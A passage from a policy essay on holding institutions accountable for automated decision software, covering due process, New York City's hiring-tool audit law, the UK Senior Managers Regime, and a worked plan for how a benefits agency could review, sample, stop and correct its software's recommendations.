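A stronger objection is that a person wronged by a decision is owed an answer about that decision. A low error rate is no answer to someone whose payments stopped because of a mistake. Marcus and colleagues accept this, so they keep the hearing at the center of their proposal. Better management can make outcomes more accurate, but it tends to replace the encounter between a person and someone responsible for her case. Even a well-designed form limits how she can tell her story. Mashaw's concerns also went beyond management. His 1976 paper, *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*,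 criticized the justices for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values that due process protects.

The argument for managerial duties is stronger for a benefits office than for a court. Mashaw distinguished the two because courts settle disputes between parties, while agencies carry out a policy. If a debtor forgets to say that a debt is too old to collect, a court that rules against her has arguably done its job. But if a disabled person presents her evidence badly and the agency denies her claim, the agency has made a mistake, because she was legally entitled to the benefit.

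### What would have to grow

An institution can outgrow even good controls. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses the term *accountability elasticity* for how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as its system does more. When elasticity is low, each expansion adds *governance debt*, which is activity the institution produces faster than it can take responsibility for it. The essay suggests asking which of these capacities would also grow if use rose a hundredfold.

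Economists calculate an elasticity by dividing one percentage change by another, though the essay gives no formula. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew by 210% and the number of reviewers by 50%, so the elasticity of its reviewing staff was about 0.24 (50 ÷ 210).

A single number would mislead the example agency, because some controls don't have to grow at the same rate. If the software produced 500,000 recommendations a day, the random sample could stay the same size. An official could switch the software off just as quickly, and a programmer could still correct a misread field for everyone with one change. But each day's delay in finding a fault would harm a hundred times as many people, so the agency would have good reason to take a larger sample.

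Staffing for appeals would have to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. At the rates assumed earlier, the agency now receives about 54 appeals a day. Suppose each takes 24 minutes, twice as long as a review, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the case must hear from the recipient and write an answer. The agency needs about four people for this work today and would need 360 after a hundredfold increase. The essay's test is most useful here. Stanford Law School also measures accountability by what the affected person can do, such as obtain an explanation or compel a correction. A manager who looked only at the error rate would not notice that these things were getting harder to do.

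### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that requiring audits may achieve little on its own. Since 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, much as a bank compares approval rates.

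The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also doesn't require employers to name a responsible executive or reconsider candidates whom a biased tool rejected.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output counts more than any other factor or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can argue that a recruiter makes the real decision, so no audit is needed. Outsiders can't see whether the recruiter follows the tool nearly every time.

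Researchers who searched employers' websites soon after enforcement began found that few had posted an audit. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many it didn't cover. The New York State Comptroller later criticized the city's enforcement, which depended largely on complaints. Rejected candidates are poorly placed to complain, because they may not know that software assessed them.

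These weaknesses come from the law's design and don't show that audits are useless. A city could require every employer with a hiring tool to register it and explain any claimed exemption. Inspectors could then check a random sample of employers without waiting for complaints. The EU's mandatory audits of large platforms avoid the first problem because regulators publicly designate which platforms must be audited.

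### Naming a responsible person

If an institution as a whole is responsible, each person in it may be able to blame someone else. British regulators had this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, because committees had made so many decisions that it was hard to hold any executive to account.

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, regulators must approve the people who take the most senior roles. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what. Regulators can act against a manager if the firm breaks the rules in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

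Regulators have applied the regime to a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank and later its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. They found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier responsible for the move, and the supplier's assurances did not excuse him.

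Regulators have brought few such cases against individuals, so the regime may mainly affect how managers behave beforehand. This effect is hard to measure. Managers may investigate problems earlier, or they may just collect documents that would help their defense.

A named owner could also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she couldn't control. The reasonable-steps test gives her some protection, because a regulator has to consider what she could have done. The institution must also give her enough power, including the power to stop the software without the finance department's permission.

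### A layered arrangement for the example agency

The example agency's ten reviewers have time for 300 reviews a day, which the agency could divide like this:

| Use of time | Share of the 300 reviews | What it achieves each day | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk cases | 100 | Catches about 10 errors | About 20 more errors that reviewers would catch in the 300 riskiest cases |
| Random sample | 75 | Catches about one error, measures the error rate and can reveal faults that the risk score misses | About 7 errors that reviewers would catch in 75 more high-risk cases |
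| Appeals | 125 | Answers about 54 people and corrects about 4 errors | About 12 errors that reviewers would catch in 125 more high-risk cases |

The figures assume, as before, that the 300 riskiest cases contain 50 evenly spread errors, that reviewers detect 60% of errors, and that 80% of wronged people who appeal succeed. Handling the appeals takes about as long as 108 reviews. The remaining time leaves some room for busy days and for rechecking sampled cases.

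On an ordinary day, this arrangement corrects about 15 of the 100 errors. Reviewers would catch at least as many by spending 43 seconds on every case, and twice as many by reading only the 300 riskiest. An agency that cared only about correcting that day's errors would therefore reject the arrangement.

The random sample is worth the time it takes if it exposes a shared fault, such as the misread income field that causes half of the agency's errors and that the risk score doesn't detect. Over ten working days, the sample would include seven or eight of these errors, and reviewers would detect four or five. If reviewers record the cause of each error, the agency can require an investigation whenever three errors within ten days have the same cause. It would then have a better than 80% chance of investigating this fault within that time. Fixing the fault would prevent 50 errors a day, more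 than the agency could prevent by dividing reviewers' time differently.

Appeals correct the fewest errors per hour of work. The agency should still spend time on them, because everyone who appeals is owed an answer, including the roughly 50 people a day whose cases were decided correctly.

The agency needs to set its stopping rule, a limit on confirmed errors, before launch, when nobody yet has a bad result to explain away. A second reviewer checks each error found in the random sample to remove false alarms. At a 2% error rate, the agency should expect about nine confirmed errors in ten working days. It could set the limit at 18. If the count for the latest ten working days reaches that limit, recommendations to reduce or stop payments no longer take effect without a proper review, and payments continue in the meantime.

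If the error rate stayed at 2%, chance alone would cause a stop less than once a year. If the rate doubled, the agency would have slightly more than a 50% chance of stopping within ten working days. By then the software would have made about 1,000 extra mistakes. A faulty update that made 1,000 recommendations wrong overnight would probably bring the count to the limit within a day or two.

A limit of 15 would raise the chance of catching a doubled error rate within ten days to about 80%, but it would also cause a few unnecessary stops a year. During each stop, the agency would keep paying some people who no longer qualify.

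The agency should name the deputy director in charge of payments as the system's owner, because she controls both the software budget and the number of reviewers. She can't delay the automatic stop at the limit, but she can stop the software earlier without asking anyone. To restart it, she must give the outside body a written explanation of what went wrong and what has changed. This slows restarting, and a cautious owner may stop the software more often than necessary.

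Before launch, she would also have to publish the results of tests on the software and the reviewers. If reviewers caught only 15% of planted errors when she had promised 60%, she would have to give them more time, improve the information they see or postpone the launch.

If the agency took ten working days to notice the misread field and another five to fix it, the fault would have produced about 750 wrong decisions. The agency should find every case that used the field and recalculate the payments without waiting for anyone to ask. If it no longer has the evidence for a case, it should decide in the recipient's favor, much as Australia refunded debts it could not justify.

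The agency would lose money and could no longer treat its old decisions as final. Some recalculations would also show that people had received too much. If the agency demanded that money back, recipients would have reason to fear the search for errors, so the agency might have to write off overpayments that were its own fault.

The duty to reopen cases gives the agency a reason not to find faults, because each one could require thousands of repayments. A state auditor could test the agency's reviewers by secretly adding 50 files with known errors to their work each month. Each month's results would show the reviewers' detection rate to within about 14 percentage points. The auditor would learn much less from rereading 100 files that the reviewers had passed in the random sample, since those files would probably contain only about one missed error.

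The auditor would need access to the files, the power to publish results and a budget that the agency doesn't control. The agency would spend about half an hour of reviewing time each day on the 50 planted files instead of on real cases.
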